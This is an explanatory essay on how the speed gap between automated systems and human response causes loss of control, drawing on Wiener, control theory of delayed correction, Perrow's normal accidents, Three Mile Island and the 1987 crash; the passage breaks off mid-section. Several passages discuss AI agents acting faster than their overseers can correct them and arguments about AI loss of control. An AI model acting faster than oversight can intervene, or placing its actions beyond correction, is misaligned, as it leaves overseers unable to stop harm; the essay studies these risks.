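# Speed gaps between automated systems and human institutions as a source of lost control

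## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Automated systems often act much faster than the people responsible for them. A trading program can send thousands of orders while its owner reads a warning message. The speed gap is the difference between the time an automated process takes to do harm and the time people need to notice and stop it. The worry that people lose control when this gap grows too wide dates back to at least 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that a fast machine might finish its work before anyone could interfere.

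Since then people have applied the argument to several kinds of system. In computer security, it concerns worms, programs that copy themselves between computers without human help. In finance, it concerns high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold most assets only briefly, and flash crashes, steep price falls over seconds or minutes that often end in a quick recovery. Liquidity, the ease of selling something at once without moving its price much, tends to disappear in a flash crash. Exchanges try to contain the damage with trading halts, or circuit breakers, which automatically pause trading when prices move past a set limit. Military analysts fear a flash war, a conflict that starts or escalates because automated military systems react to each other before people can intervene. Lawyers call a slower version the pacing problem, the tendency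 of law and regulation to change more slowly than the technology they govern. The newest case is the AI agent, an AI system that carries out a sequence of actions towards a goal with little or no approval of each step.

### The premises

Stripped of its examples, the argument runs like this:

1. An automated system completes its decision loop, the repeated cycle of observing, deciding and acting, faster than people and organisations complete theirs.
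2. Harm can build up over the machine's loops before people have completed one of their own.
3. People need time to correct a problem.
4. So the correction comes too late.

Speed alone does not cause a loss of control. A pocket calculator does arithmetic faster than any accountant, yet people still control calculators. The argument depends mostly on the claim that harm builds up inside the loop, and much of the disagreement is about how often that happens and why.

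Someone could accept all of this and still have a machine make the corrections. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, a wiki entry on a version of the argument about human extinction from AI, includes the counterargument that AI will probably speed up the detection of risks and the response to them, as well as the arrival of new ones. A lag also doesn't prove that anything will go wrong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that existing restrictions may already cover a change in an automated system, and that the system's owners can hold the change back until they have a response ready.

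The decision loop is an old idea from engineering. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, divide it into sensing, decision-making and intervention, and trace it through cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things) and the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop of the American military strategist John Boyd. It is a loop because each round of sensing picks up the effects of the last intervention. A thermostat reads the temperature, compares it with the setting, turns the heating on or off, and reads again. A company runs a similar loop when it uses sales figures and board meetings to make decisions.

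A control loop can fail just because it runs too slowly. Chin and colleagues give the example of a thermostat that measures the room once a year, which will not keep anyone comfortable however powerful the heater is. The loop has to run fast enough to keep up with changes in the weather. Similarly, people do not need to match a machine's speed to control it, but they do need to intervene before it causes harm.

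### Response time and the condition for control

Response time runs from the start of a problem to an effective correction. It has four parts: noticing, understanding, authorising and acting. The most careful account of them comes from nuclear power, where regulators have to estimate whether a control-room crew will act in time. Xing, Chang and DeJesus (2020), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, a method that they wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, list what uses up the minutes:

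- **Noticing** can include travelling to an instrument, reading it and confirming the reading.
- **Understanding** slows down when readings conflict, or when the crew has to wait for the plant to change further before the pattern becomes clear.
- **Authorising** belongs to decision-making in their scheme, and takes longer when a decision has to pass through a hierarchy or wait for a consensus.
- **Acting** covers reaching the site, fetching tools, doing the work and checking that it worked.

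Coordination between teams can add to any of these. The parts can also overlap, and Sienicki and Sienicki note that an automatic limit may act before anyone understands the problem. With that caveat, the basic condition for control is a sum:

noticing + understanding + authorising + acting < *T*

Here *T* is the time from the start of the problem until the harm can no longer be undone. Engineers at chemical plants have long used a similar quantity. *Process Safety Time*, a definition from EEMUA, a British association of industrial equipment users, describes the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act.

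None of these times is fixed in practice, so Xing and colleagues turn the comparison into a probability. If both the time required and the time available follow a bell curve, the chance of being too late is

*P* = 1 − Φ( (mean available − mean required) / √(σ²available + σ²required) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is a standard deviation. In their example a crew needs 20 minutes on average, give or take 2, and has 30 minutes, give or take 3. The chance of missing the deadline is about 0.27%. Put 25 minutes in place of 20 and the same formula gives about 8%, with the plant behaving exactly as before. This figure assumes that the crew works at its normal pace. Xing and colleagues count the mistakes people make under time pressure separately, so the real risk is higher.

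The supervisor must meet the deadline and also have an effective intervention available. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026), a paper on groups of interacting AI agents, requires that some authorised intervention can still prevent the harm while keeping the service running, and that the supervisor can carry it out within the time and resources available. For an action that nobody can reverse, *T* is close to zero from the moment the machine acts. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises this problem about kill switches and rollbacks for AI agents.

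### An example with numbers

Suppose an online retailer's refund program malfunctions and starts paying unrequested refunds. It pays one £50 refund a second, or £3,000 a minute. The bank can cancel a payment up to 60 minutes after it is sent. After that the money can't be recovered, so *T* is 60 minutes.

On a weekday, a clerk notices the problem after 15 minutes, an engineer takes 20 to find the cause, the finance director takes 10 to approve a shutdown, and the engineer takes 5 to stop the program and cancel the payments. On a Sunday, the other steps take the same time, but the finance director's phone is off and getting approval from a deputy takes 40 minutes.

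| | Noticing | Understanding | Authorising | Acting | Response time | Lost for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday | 15 min | 20 min | 10 min | 5 min | 50 min | £0 |
| Sunday | 15 min | 20 min | 40 min | 5 min | 80 min | £60,000 |

The Sunday loss is the money the program paid out in its first 20 minutes, because that money was past the bank's limit by minute 80. The program ran at the same speed on both days.

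If the program were ten times faster, the retailer would still get everything back on the weekday but would lose £600,000 on the Sunday. The extra speed multiplies the loss once the retailer has missed the deadline, but doesn't affect whether it misses it. Speed does affect this if the deadline depends on a running total. Suppose the retailer has £600,000 in its account, and the day's wages will bounce if the account is emptied. At the original speed that takes 200 minutes, which is ample time. At ten times the speed it takes 20 minutes, and even the weekday team acts far too late. Speed alone decides the outcome only in cases like this, where the machine's speed determines *T*.

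### Why better brakes are not enough

AI Impacts compares this sum to a car's stopping distance, which is the distance the car covers while the driver reacts plus the distance it covers while braking. Britain's Highway Code gives 9 + 14 = 23 metres at 30 mph and 21 + 75 = 96 metres at 70 mph, according to Chalkdust's *Stopping distances in the Highway Code are wrong*. Even if the brakes stopped the car instantly, it would still travel 9 metres at 30 mph while the driver reacted.

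The 9-metre figure is also optimistic. It assumes an alert driver who reacts in 0.67 seconds, according to Brake, a British road safety charity. A literature review by the Transport Research Laboratory for the charity put the average at 1.5 seconds, which adds 11 metres at 30 mph. At that speed, an average driver would reach a child who steps out 18 metres ahead before starting to brake.

Like a better brake, a kill switch shortens the time spent acting, which took the retailer 5 minutes out of 80. The comparison with driving has limits. At 70 mph, better brakes would help a great deal because braking makes up most of the stopping distance, and shortening the longest part generally helps most. A driver also needs no permission to brake, whereas in an organisation authorising can be the longest part.

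### What "lost control" means

In writing about AI, "loss of control" usually means that people can no longer constrain an AI system. Chin and colleagues instead define control as a person's "ability to set plausibly attainable goals, and reliably achieve those goals". By this definition, someone who can no longer do this has lost control, even if the AI system is still constrained.

Under this definition, control can be lost without anyone gaining it. The retailer lost control of its money for over an hour that Sunday, but no thief or rival gained that control, and neither did the program, which only repeated a faulty payment. The definition also covers cases in which no single machine malfunctions, such as when two programs each behave as intended but together produce a result that neither owner wanted. This is an advantage over the definition in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*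 (Scharre, 2016), a report for an American defence think tank, which describes a loss of effective control as a system no longer behaving as its operator intends.

Under such a wide definition, losing control is common. Chin and colleagues accept this, and add that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. A delivery company whose driver crashes has lost control of one truck but can send another. Any claim about lost control therefore needs to specify who lost it, and of what.

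### Feedback, coupling and where the person sits

A positive feedback loop is a cycle in which an effect strengthens its own cause, as when falling prices trigger more selling. Chin and colleagues mention two booksellers on Amazon whose repricing programs reacted to each other until one book was priced at more than $23 million. Growth of this kind often has a doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. An error that doubles every 10 minutes is 32 times its original size after the retailer's weekday response time and 256 times after the Sunday one.

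Tight coupling is a lack of slack in a system, so that a disturbance in one part passes to the next before anyone can step in. The bank's 60-minute window is slack. If the bank made every payment final at once, the retailer's fault would be tightly coupled to its losses. The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory of accidents around the idea.

In Scharre's account, a machine with a human in the loop does a task and then waits for a person's approval before continuing. With a human on the loop, it continues unless the person watching steps in, so it keeps acting during the time that person takes to respond. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper on military AI from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that under real conditions the speed mismatch turns this kind of supervision into rubber-stamping.

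People can also decide beforehand by setting pre-authorised limits, which are bounds within which a machine may act at its own speed. A trading halt is one example, and a cap on refunds per hour would have saved the retailer £60,000. The Cove, an Australian Army website, similarly says that a person "starts the loop" with smart sea mines and some missile defences, giving their input before the weapon is in use.

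The drawback of limits is that people must anticipate problems instead of reacting to them. Scharre treats effective control as two abilities, predicting what a system will do and correcting it when the prediction fails, and limits depend on the first. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a safety-engineering paper, describes the same difficulty with AI. A controller who is too slow to react may have to act on predictions, which may be poor when the system is fast and complex.

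### The rival view

The main rival explanation is that runaway failures come from tight coupling and positive feedback, and that speed by itself explains little. Fast machines routinely run without incident, while a bank run can ruin a bank with no machine involved. On this view, a speed gap leaves less time to correct a failure that the system's structure had already made possible. The remedy would be to add slack and break the feedback, whereas the speed argument implies slowing the machine or speeding up the human response. A single disaster usually fits both explanations because coupling, feedback and machine speed can all shorten *T*. Better evidence would come from slow systems that had runaway failures, fast ones that failed harmlessly, and cases where someone changed the speed but not the structure. The two views are compatible, and Scharre more or less holds both. He calls the time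 between failure and correction a key element of risk, and he also holds that complex, tightly coupled systems will have accidents that better design can make rarer but never rule out.

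## 1960: Wiener's warning and the mathematics of late correction

In December 1959 Norbert Wiener, a mathematics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lectured in Chicago on the consequences of automation. *Science* published a version of the lecture on 6 May 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. In it, Wiener (1960) argued against the popular belief that a machine can only do what its makers put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course.

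Wiener accepted that people may be unable to build a machine whose workings they would never come to understand. But understanding it may take them longer than the machine takes to do its work, in some cases years or generations. Criticism that arrives after the machine has finished does no good. He argued that to prevent disasters, people's understanding has to keep pace with the machine's performance.

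Wiener's main evidence was an IBM program that played checkers and learned from its own games. After 10 to 20 hours of play it could beat the man who had programmed it, sometimes with tactics nobody had foreseen. Wiener concluded that designers of such programs have no working understanding of many of the steps by which the machine reaches its decisions. He thought armies might one day use learning machines to decide when to launch a nuclear attack. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, and if the games were scored wrongly, it might win on points while destroying the country it was defending.

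Wiener gave several examples of control that comes too late. A driver sees a wall, but the car hits it before the driver can react and stop. In the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy sets a broom to carrying water and nearly drowns before his master comes home. If he had needed to look up the counter-spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it.

Wiener also compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia. The patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but the patient can't stand up without a sense of the body's position. Similarly, an operator may have a working off switch but not know when to use it until it is too late.

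### The bottle factory

The last example is a bottle factory whose owner has programmed it for maximum productivity. It makes far more bottles than it can sell, and the unsold stock may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

This disaster was slow. Anyone walking through the warehouse could have seen the stacks rise each week, and six months is plenty of time to switch off a bottling line. The owner failed because he took six months to find out. In the terms of the previous section, noticing used up nearly all of his response time. A slower factory would have made fewer bottles in that time, but a weekly stock count would have saved him at almost any production speed.

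Wiener's article warns about mismatched time scales in general, though people often remember it as a warning about speed. The journalist Doug Hill, in *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* (Technology and Society, 2017), writes that Wiener often treated speed as the most basic reason why technology escapes control, and connects the passage about the car with the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010. The text gives this reading good support, since Wiener calls the difference in time scales between a person and a much faster machine one of the chief causes of danger. But in the next sentence he adds that similar problems arise whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, "irrespective of which system is the faster". His example of a slow partner is science, in which 50 years are like a day in a person's life, so a scientist can hardly tell whether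 the work is serving the ends he cares about. The ataxia patient and the factory owner also fit this broader reading, because they lack timely information even though neither faces a fast machine.

### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher behind the checkers program, replied to Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*). He argued that a machine's apparent intentions are the ones its programmer specified in advance, or others that follow from them by the programmer's own rules (Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*).

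This is a reasonable answer to someone who fears that machines will develop wishes of their own, and Wiener invited it by comparing intelligent machines to a clever slave who ends up dominating his master. But it doesn't address his point about time. Neither the bottle factory nor the apprentice's broom has intentions of its own. The factory does exactly what its owner intended, and it ruins him because he finds out too late what that intention led to.

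Burck (1964), *Will the computer outwit man?*, a feature in *Fortune*, reports Samuel's later explanation of why the program beat him. It knew nothing that people could not know, but its speed, memory and accuracy let it do in a few seconds an analysis that would take a person years. Samuel found this reassuring, but it is very close to Wiener's premise that a programmer can know all the rules and still be unable to work out in time what they will produce. According to Burck, Samuel also held that people's ability to control a brain-like machine would grow as their understanding grew. Wiener could have agreed and still asked when people would gain that understanding.

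The two men were closer on the remedy. If a machine's purposes come entirely from its programmer, the programmer can correct them before switching it on. For machines too fast to interrupt, Wiener likewise advised making quite sure beforehand that the purpose is the one people really want, though he was less hopeful that people would manage it. Samuel never accepted Wiener's view. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, described Wiener's fears as "largely unjustified" and said that computers had done a great deal of good. He was judging two decades of experience, which left open whether late correction can work.

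### Correcting on old information

Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems by feedback, has a precise answer to that last question. The simplest equation for delayed correction is

*x*′(*t*) = −*k* · *x*(*t* − *τ*)

Here *x* is the error, meaning the distance from where things should be, and *x*′ is its rate of change. The delay is *τ*, so at time *t* the controller responds to the error from time *t* − *τ*. The strength of the correction is *k*. If *k* is 0.2 per month, the controller removes 20% of the reported error each month.

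Suppose the factory owner now gets stock reports, but they are six months old. His stock has been 1,000 bottles too high for some time, and he adjusts production in proportion to the surplus in the latest report.

With *k* = 0.2 he reduces the stock by 200 bottles a month. The surplus is gone after five months, but the reports still show 1,000 too many, so he keeps cutting. The stock falls to 700 bottles short, and he then overcorrects to a surplus of about 460. The swings keep shrinking until the stock settles.

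With *k* = 0.5 he clears the surplus in two months and again keeps cutting. The shortage reaches 2,500 bottles and the next surplus about 5,600. Each swing is larger than the last, although he is only applying the same rule more strongly.

The dividing line is *kτ* = π/2, or about 1.57. With a six-month delay, that limits *k* to about 0.26 per month. On the dividing line the swings neither grow nor shrink, so the error follows a sine wave, *x* = sin *ωt*, where *ω* sets how quickly it swings. Its rate of change is *ω* cos *ωt*, which according to the equation must equal −*k* sin(*ωt* − *ωτ*). If *ωτ* = π/2, the right side becomes *k* cos *ωt*, so the two sides match when *k* = *ω*, which gives *kτ* = π/2. The correction then arrives a quarter of a cycle late, so it pushes hardest just as the error passes through zero.

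Wang (2014), in *On the Instability and Critical Damping Conditions*, gives a longer derivation, also with elementary mathematics. At a second threshold, *kτ* = 1/e (about 0.37), the error dies away fastest without swinging. Wang notes that this condition had turned up in studies of how houseflies and tiger beetles chase things. *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (2020) describes the whole range: below 1/e the error can fade without swinging, between 1/e and π/2 it swings and settles, and above π/2 the swings grow without bound. To avoid swings altogether, the factory owner can remove no more than about 6% of the reported surplus each month.

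So if a problem doesn't grow by itself, people can correct it after any delay, provided they correct it gently enough, though gentler corrections take longer.

### An error that grows by itself

Many of the problems in the speed argument do grow by themselves, because of a positive feedback loop. To allow for this, the equation needs another term:

*x*′(*t*) = *a* · *x*(*t*) − *k* · *x*(*t* − *τ*)

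Without correction, the error grows as e^(*at*), where *a* is its growth rate, and doubles every ln 2 / *a*, or about 0.69/*a*. A gentle correction is no longer safe, because the error can outgrow it. The limit on delay is also much stricter than before. If *aτ* is 1 or more, no correction strength *k* works, so the delay *τ* must be shorter than 1/*a*, or about 1.44 doubling times.

The proof again looks for the point at which the error swings steadily.

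1. With no delay the equation is *x*′ = (*a* − *k*)*x*, and the error shrinks only if *k* is greater than *a*. A delay doesn't relax this requirement.
2. Choose any *k* greater than *a* and lengthen the delay little by little from zero. At first the error still dies out. At some critical delay it stops dying out, and there it swings by a constant amount, so *x* = cos *ωt*.
3. Put this into the equation. The left side is −*ω* sin *ωt*. The right side is *a* cos *ωt* − *k* cos(*ωt* − *θ*), where *θ* is short for *ωτ*.
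4. Expand the last cosine as cos *ωt* cos *θ* + sin *ωt* sin *θ*. The two sides must agree at every moment, so the cosine parts must match and so must the sine parts. This gives *a* = *k* cos *θ* and *ω* = *k* sin *θ*.
5. Divide the second of these by the first to get *ω*/*a* = tan *θ*. Because *ω* = *θ*/*τ*, this rearranges to *aτ* = *θ*/tan *θ*.
6. As the delay grows from zero, the first solution has *θ* between 0 and π/2. In that range tan *θ* is always larger than *θ*, so *aτ* is less than 1.

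Whatever strength the controller chose in step 2, the correction fails before the delay reaches 1/*a*. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025) prove this in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* and remark that nobody had stated it explicitly before. Researchers already knew that a given correction fails if the delay is long enough. The new result sets one limit for corrections of every strength.

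Nishiguchi (2021), in *Stability region and critical delay*, gives a single formula that contains both results. For *k* greater than *a*, the correction works at every delay shorter than

*τ*(critical) = arccos(*a*/*k*) / √(*k*² − *a*²)

and fails at every longer one, so a controller can't get back to safety by waiting even longer. With *a* = 0 the formula reduces to π/(2*k*), which is the earlier limit. As *k* comes down towards *a*, it approaches 1/*a*. The correction that tolerates the longest delay is therefore one only slightly stronger than the growth, which is an uncomfortable place to be, since it barely reduces the error.

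### One minute or two

If an error starts at 100 and doubles every minute, *a* is about 0.69 per minute. Nothing corrects the error until the delay has passed.

With a delay of one minute, *aτ* is 0.69 and correction is possible. Nishiguchi's formula puts the workable strengths between about 0.69 and 1.16 per minute. With a delay of two minutes, *aτ* is 1.39 and no strength works. Solving the equation for three cases gives these errors:

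| Minute | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-minute delay, *k* = 0.9 | 100 | 220 | 64 | −82 | −68 | 11 | 39 |
| 2-minute delay, *k* = 0.9 | 100 | 400 | 880 | 1,288 | 1,019 | −875 | −5,275 |
| 2-minute delay, *k* = 2 | 100 | 400 | 0 | −3,200 | −4,267 | 21,333 | 64,853 |

A negative number means the correction has overshot. In the first row, each swing is less than half the size of the previous one, and the error settles. The second row has the same correction with one more minute of delay. In the third row, the correction is stronger, and the error is zero at minute 4. But the controller is still responding to the error of 400 from two minutes earlier, and by minute 6 the error is eight times that size in the opposite direction.

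A correction must be strong enough to stop the growth but not so strong that it overshoots. The range of strengths that work narrows as the delay lengthens and disappears when the delay reaches 1.44 doubling times.

### Where the machine's speed comes in

The rule contains a growth rate and a delay, but not the number of operations the machine performs per second. If a very fast computer runs a process whose errors double once a year, its supervisors have about 17 months to respond. If a rumour spread by word of mouth doubles every day, anyone trying to correct it has about 35 hours.

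Machine speed can still matter a great deal, because it often sets the growth rate, *a*. A program that copies itself in a second will usually spread faster than one that takes an hour. But if a fast machine has no feedback loop, *a* is zero and the 1.44 limit doesn't apply. So the rival view in the previous section is right that self-feeding growth creates the limit, and the speed argument is right that human delay decides whether people respond within it. Every part of response time counts towards *τ*, including the wait for someone's approval. If the retailer's error had doubled every 10 minutes, the limit would have been about 14 minutes, and the clerk needed 15 just to notice the error.

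The rule applies only to steering, where a controller keeps adjusting in proportion to the error. A shutdown that works ends the growth whenever it arrives, so a delay only increases the damage done before then. The retailer's shutdown would still have worked if it had come later, but the damage would have been greater.

The rule also assumes that the error can go both ways, as when a ship drifts left or right of its course. A count of infected computers can't fall below zero, so a strong enough correction could wipe out an infection even after a long delay. The strength needed grows exponentially with the delay. At a delay of ten doubling times, the correction must be able to remove about 377 times the number in the old report during each delay period. Acting late therefore still makes control much harder, but there is no sharp cut-off after which it becomes impossible.

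In other systems the limit on delay is shorter than 1.44 doubling times. Kunisch and Rodrigues point out that in some systems that obey wave-type equations, an arbitrarily small delay can make a stabilising correction destabilising.

### Prediction

The analysis so far assumes that the controller reacts to the old error as if it were the current one. A better controller would predict the error at the time its correction takes effect and respond to that. Kunisch and Rodrigues's controller does this by estimating the present state, multiplying it by the growth expected over the delay, and adding the effect of corrections already on their way.

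The factory owner could do this calculation by hand. His surplus doesn't grow by itself, so he only has to keep track of his own orders. If the report shows 1,000 bottles too many and he has already cut the stock by 500 since the report's date, he should correct for only the remaining 500. Most of his wild swings came from correcting for the same bottles repeatedly.

A perfect forecast makes it possible to correct even the error that doubles every minute. With a two-minute delay and *k* = 0.9, the error still reaches 400 before the first correction takes effect, then shrinks steadily to about 50 at minute 12. Without a forecast, the same correction left the error at −5,275 by that point. *Rapid stabilizability of infinite-dimensional control systems with time delays* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for a class of systems, showing that a delayed system can be steadied as rapidly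 as one with no delay if the controller can use the system's history as well as its latest state.

However, the forecast cannot slow the error's growth before the first correction arrives. Over ten doubling times, the error becomes 1,024 times as large. If the harm becomes irreversible at 500 times the original error, even a correction based on a perfect forecast comes too late.

A forecast also multiplies any mistake in the reading by the same factor. If the reading is off by 1, the forecast ten doubling times ahead is off by 1,024. Getting the growth rate wrong is about as bad. Suppose the delay is ten minutes and the controller believes that the error doubles every 60 seconds when it really doubles every 50. The forecast multiplies the reading by 1,024 when the true factor is 4,096, so the correction is a quarter of the size needed. With a delay of one minute, the same misjudgement would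 hardly matter, because the forecast would multiply the reading by 2 when the true factor is 2.3.

Prediction fails for events that begin during the delay, such as a second fault or an opponent's change of tactics after seeing the first correction. A learning machine's past behaviour is also a poor guide to its next move. Wiener described how the checkers program would periodically stop and use its record of past games to change the weight it gave to each feature of the board, so a trick that had beaten it before might no longer work.

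## 1979 to 1988: tightly coupled systems and the market crash of October 1987

Wiener and Samuel argued about a single machine and the person running it. The rival view, that runaway failures come from tight coupling and feedback, grew out of an accident in a much larger system, the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. Four things went wrong within 13 seconds, and the operators took more than two hours to work out what was happening. The case is central to *Normal Accidents* (1984), by the American sociologist Charles Perrow.

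### Thirteen seconds at Three Mile Island

The plant's primary loop carried heat from the reactor core in water kept under enough pressure not to boil. It passed the heat to a secondary loop, where water turned to steam and drove the turbine. The first pump feeding the secondary loop stopped 36 seconds after 4 a.m., according to the President's Commission's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, and the safety system shut down the turbine two seconds later.

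*Book Review*, a summary of Perrow's book for a university course, describes the four failures:

1. The pumps stopped, probably because about a cupful of leaked water had caused a false control signal.
2. Emergency pumps started, but they were pumping against valves that maintenance workers had closed two days earlier. A repair tag hid one of the two warning lights.
3. Pressure rose in the primary loop, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve then stuck open, so cooling water kept escaping.
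4. A light on the control panel indicated that the relief valve was closed. It actually showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a core keeps producing heat for days after shutdown. The operators found the closed valves after eight minutes. The relief valve leaked for about 140 minutes, and the reactor lost a third of its cooling water.

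Meanwhile the operators made things worse by cutting the supply of emergency cooling water. Their training had stressed that they must never let the pressuriser, a tank that absorbs shocks in the primary loop, fill with water, and their instruments showed it filling. At one stage the loop was losing more than 800 gallons a minute and receiving 50, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, and over half the core melted.

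The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found human, institutional and mechanical failures, and said deficient training had left the operators unprepared. Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on his theory, emphasises that the operators followed their training. Three of the four failures had happened before, and the plant could easily have coped with any of them alone. He attributes the accident to how the failures combined. He credits someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest of the core.

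No crew could have reacted within 13 seconds, but this one had well over an hour to close a backup valve and stop the leak. They spent nearly all of their response time working out what was wrong, and an instrument that showed the leaking valve's true position might have saved most of that time.

### Complexity and coupling

Perrow attributed such accidents to two properties of a system. The first is interactive complexity, the tendency of separate failures to affect each other in ways that nobody expected or can easily see. Its signs include parts that sit close together, components that serve several functions, feedback loops, controls that affect each other, and instruments that measure things indirectly.

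Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (second edition, 1999) describes an accident on the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, then along a shaft into the hot engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The designers had never meant the tank and the engine room to be connected.

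The other property is tight coupling, the lack of slack described earlier. Perrow's marks of it are:

- The process can't wait until someone attends to it.
- Its steps must happen in a fixed order.
- There is only one way to reach the goal.
- There is little to spare in supplies, equipment or staff.
- Backups and substitutes exist only if the designers provided them.

He treated the two properties as independent, which gives four kinds of system:

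| | Predictable interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |

When a dam fails, people may be unable to stop the flood, but they understand what is happening. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but it can find a substitute for an absent teacher and reverse a bad decision.

Perrow's argument that some accidents are unavoidable depends on a system being both complex and tightly coupled. Any part of a system can fail, so sooner or later several will fail together in a combination that nobody foresaw. People can improvise in a loosely coupled system, but in a tightly coupled one they mostly have to rely on built-in safeguards, which designers can only create for problems they have thought of. Adding more safeguards also adds more parts, which can fail in new combinations.

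Perrow thought better management would not remove the difficulty. Tight coupling requires quick decisions from the top, where people can see the whole system, while complexity requires decisions by the operators on the spot, who can best make sense of small, odd failures. An organisation can hardly do both. He called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, although they may be very rare. He recommended redesigning the most dangerous systems, scaling them back or giving them up.

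### How much of tight coupling is speed?

Perrow's definition of tight coupling includes time. At the start of the book he describes tightly coupled systems as ones where "processes happen very fast and can't be turned off", where people can't isolate the failed parts, or where there is no other safe way to keep going. *Book Review* adds that a system is not tightly coupled if everything in it happens slowly compared with human thinking, which is very close to saying that tight coupling requires a speed gap. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary from a US government health agency, defines tight coupling by time alone, as a process having to finish within a certain period once it has started.

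When one person blames a disaster on speed and another blames tight coupling, they may be describing the same thing. But speed and coupling can vary separately. Spare supplies and alternative methods give people more time however fast the machine runs, and a fast process can be loosely coupled if there is room to correct mistakes, as when air traffic controllers keep jets far apart.

Interactive complexity lengthens the time people need to understand the problem, whereas tight coupling shortens *T*, the time available in the condition for control given earlier. The tanker accident lasted several hours, and the crew still mistakenly spread the burning oil by spraying water on it.

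### Critics and defenders

The engineer Nancy Leveson has long argued that Perrow's theory is too pessimistic. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues accept that complexity and coupling matter but say that Perrow's classification does not match accident records. He classed aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex, tightly coupled systems, yet airlines have very few accidents, and no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident by then. Mining, which he classed as loosely coupled, is dangerous.

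Perrow replies that his theory is about system accidents, in which several failures interact. Most mining accidents involve the failure of a single component, and more care could prevent them. The theory also predicts only that system accidents will happen, not how often. His reply is consistent, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since a good safety record doesn't count against it.

Leveson and colleagues also find the definitions vague. Perrow listed features rather than defining a measure, and classified whole industries even though designs within an industry differ. He admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred how tightly coupled some systems were from how often they had accidents, which would make the argument circular. He later cited Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker, who measured complexity and coupling in chemical plants and found support for the theory.

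Leveson and colleagues also object that an accident can happen without anything failing. As the Mars Polar Lander descended in 1999, its legs unfolded and produced a brief false signal, as engineers knew they would. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines, and the spacecraft crashed. Every part had met its specification, but the designers had missed how the legs and the software would interact. Leveson and colleagues therefore see safety as a matter of designing the whole system. Engineers can remove a hazard, simplify the system or add slack without adding the complexity that Perrow feared.

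Perrow agreed that looser designs were possible. He wrote that Canadian reactors were reportedly more forgiving than American ones and much less efficient. Much of this dispute is about whether companies will pay for slack, and Perrow doubted that they would.

Researchers at Berkeley also challenged him. They studied air traffic control, aircraft carriers and a Californian power grid, and found that these hazardous organisations were far more reliable than existing theory predicted, according to Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*. They attributed this to practices such as constant training, attention to small problems, and letting front-line staff make decisions in a crisis.

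Leveson and colleagues reply that these organisations were never very tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into separate sectors, and an aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay its landings. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor may abort a landing, so almost no response time is spent getting authorisation. This works because aborting nearly always leaves the plane somewhere safe. At a busy airport, however, a pilot who aborts a landing may fly close to a plane taking off from a crossing runway.

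The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories against accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons, and Perrow reports that Sagan found the Berkeley view inadequate. Leveson and colleagues say that the same near misses could be evidence either that the armed forces were lucky or that their defences worked well. Perrow became somewhat more optimistic after 1 January 2000, when many computers failed to handle the new date but the failures stayed isolated. He concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought.

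### The crash of October 1987

Perrow's article lists financial systems among those his theory covers, and a test came three years after his book appeared. On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6%. The largest one-day fall in the 1929 crash was 12.8%. President Reagan appointed a commission led by the banker Nicholas Brady, which published its report as the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988).

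The decline began the previous Wednesday, after news of a larger trade deficit than traders expected and a proposal in Congress to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers. By Friday evening the Dow had lost about 10%. The Task Force concluded that portfolio insurance did much to turn the decline into a collapse.

Portfolio insurance is a trading strategy meant to limit an investor's losses. A computer model calculates how much of a fund, such as a pension fund, should be in stocks at each level of the market. The fund sells as prices fall and buys as they rise. Most portfolio insurers sold stock index futures, contracts whose value follows a large basket of stocks, because these were quicker and cheaper to trade than the stocks.

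This is reasonable for one small investor. When many large investors do it together, their selling lowers prices, which triggers more selling under their models in a positive feedback loop.

### The feedback in numbers

A typical portfolio insurance model called for selling at least 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall in the market, or about 2% for each 1% fall. The Task Force estimated that portfolio insurers managed $60 billion to $90 billion. At the lower figure, each 1% fall called for about $1.2 billion of sales.

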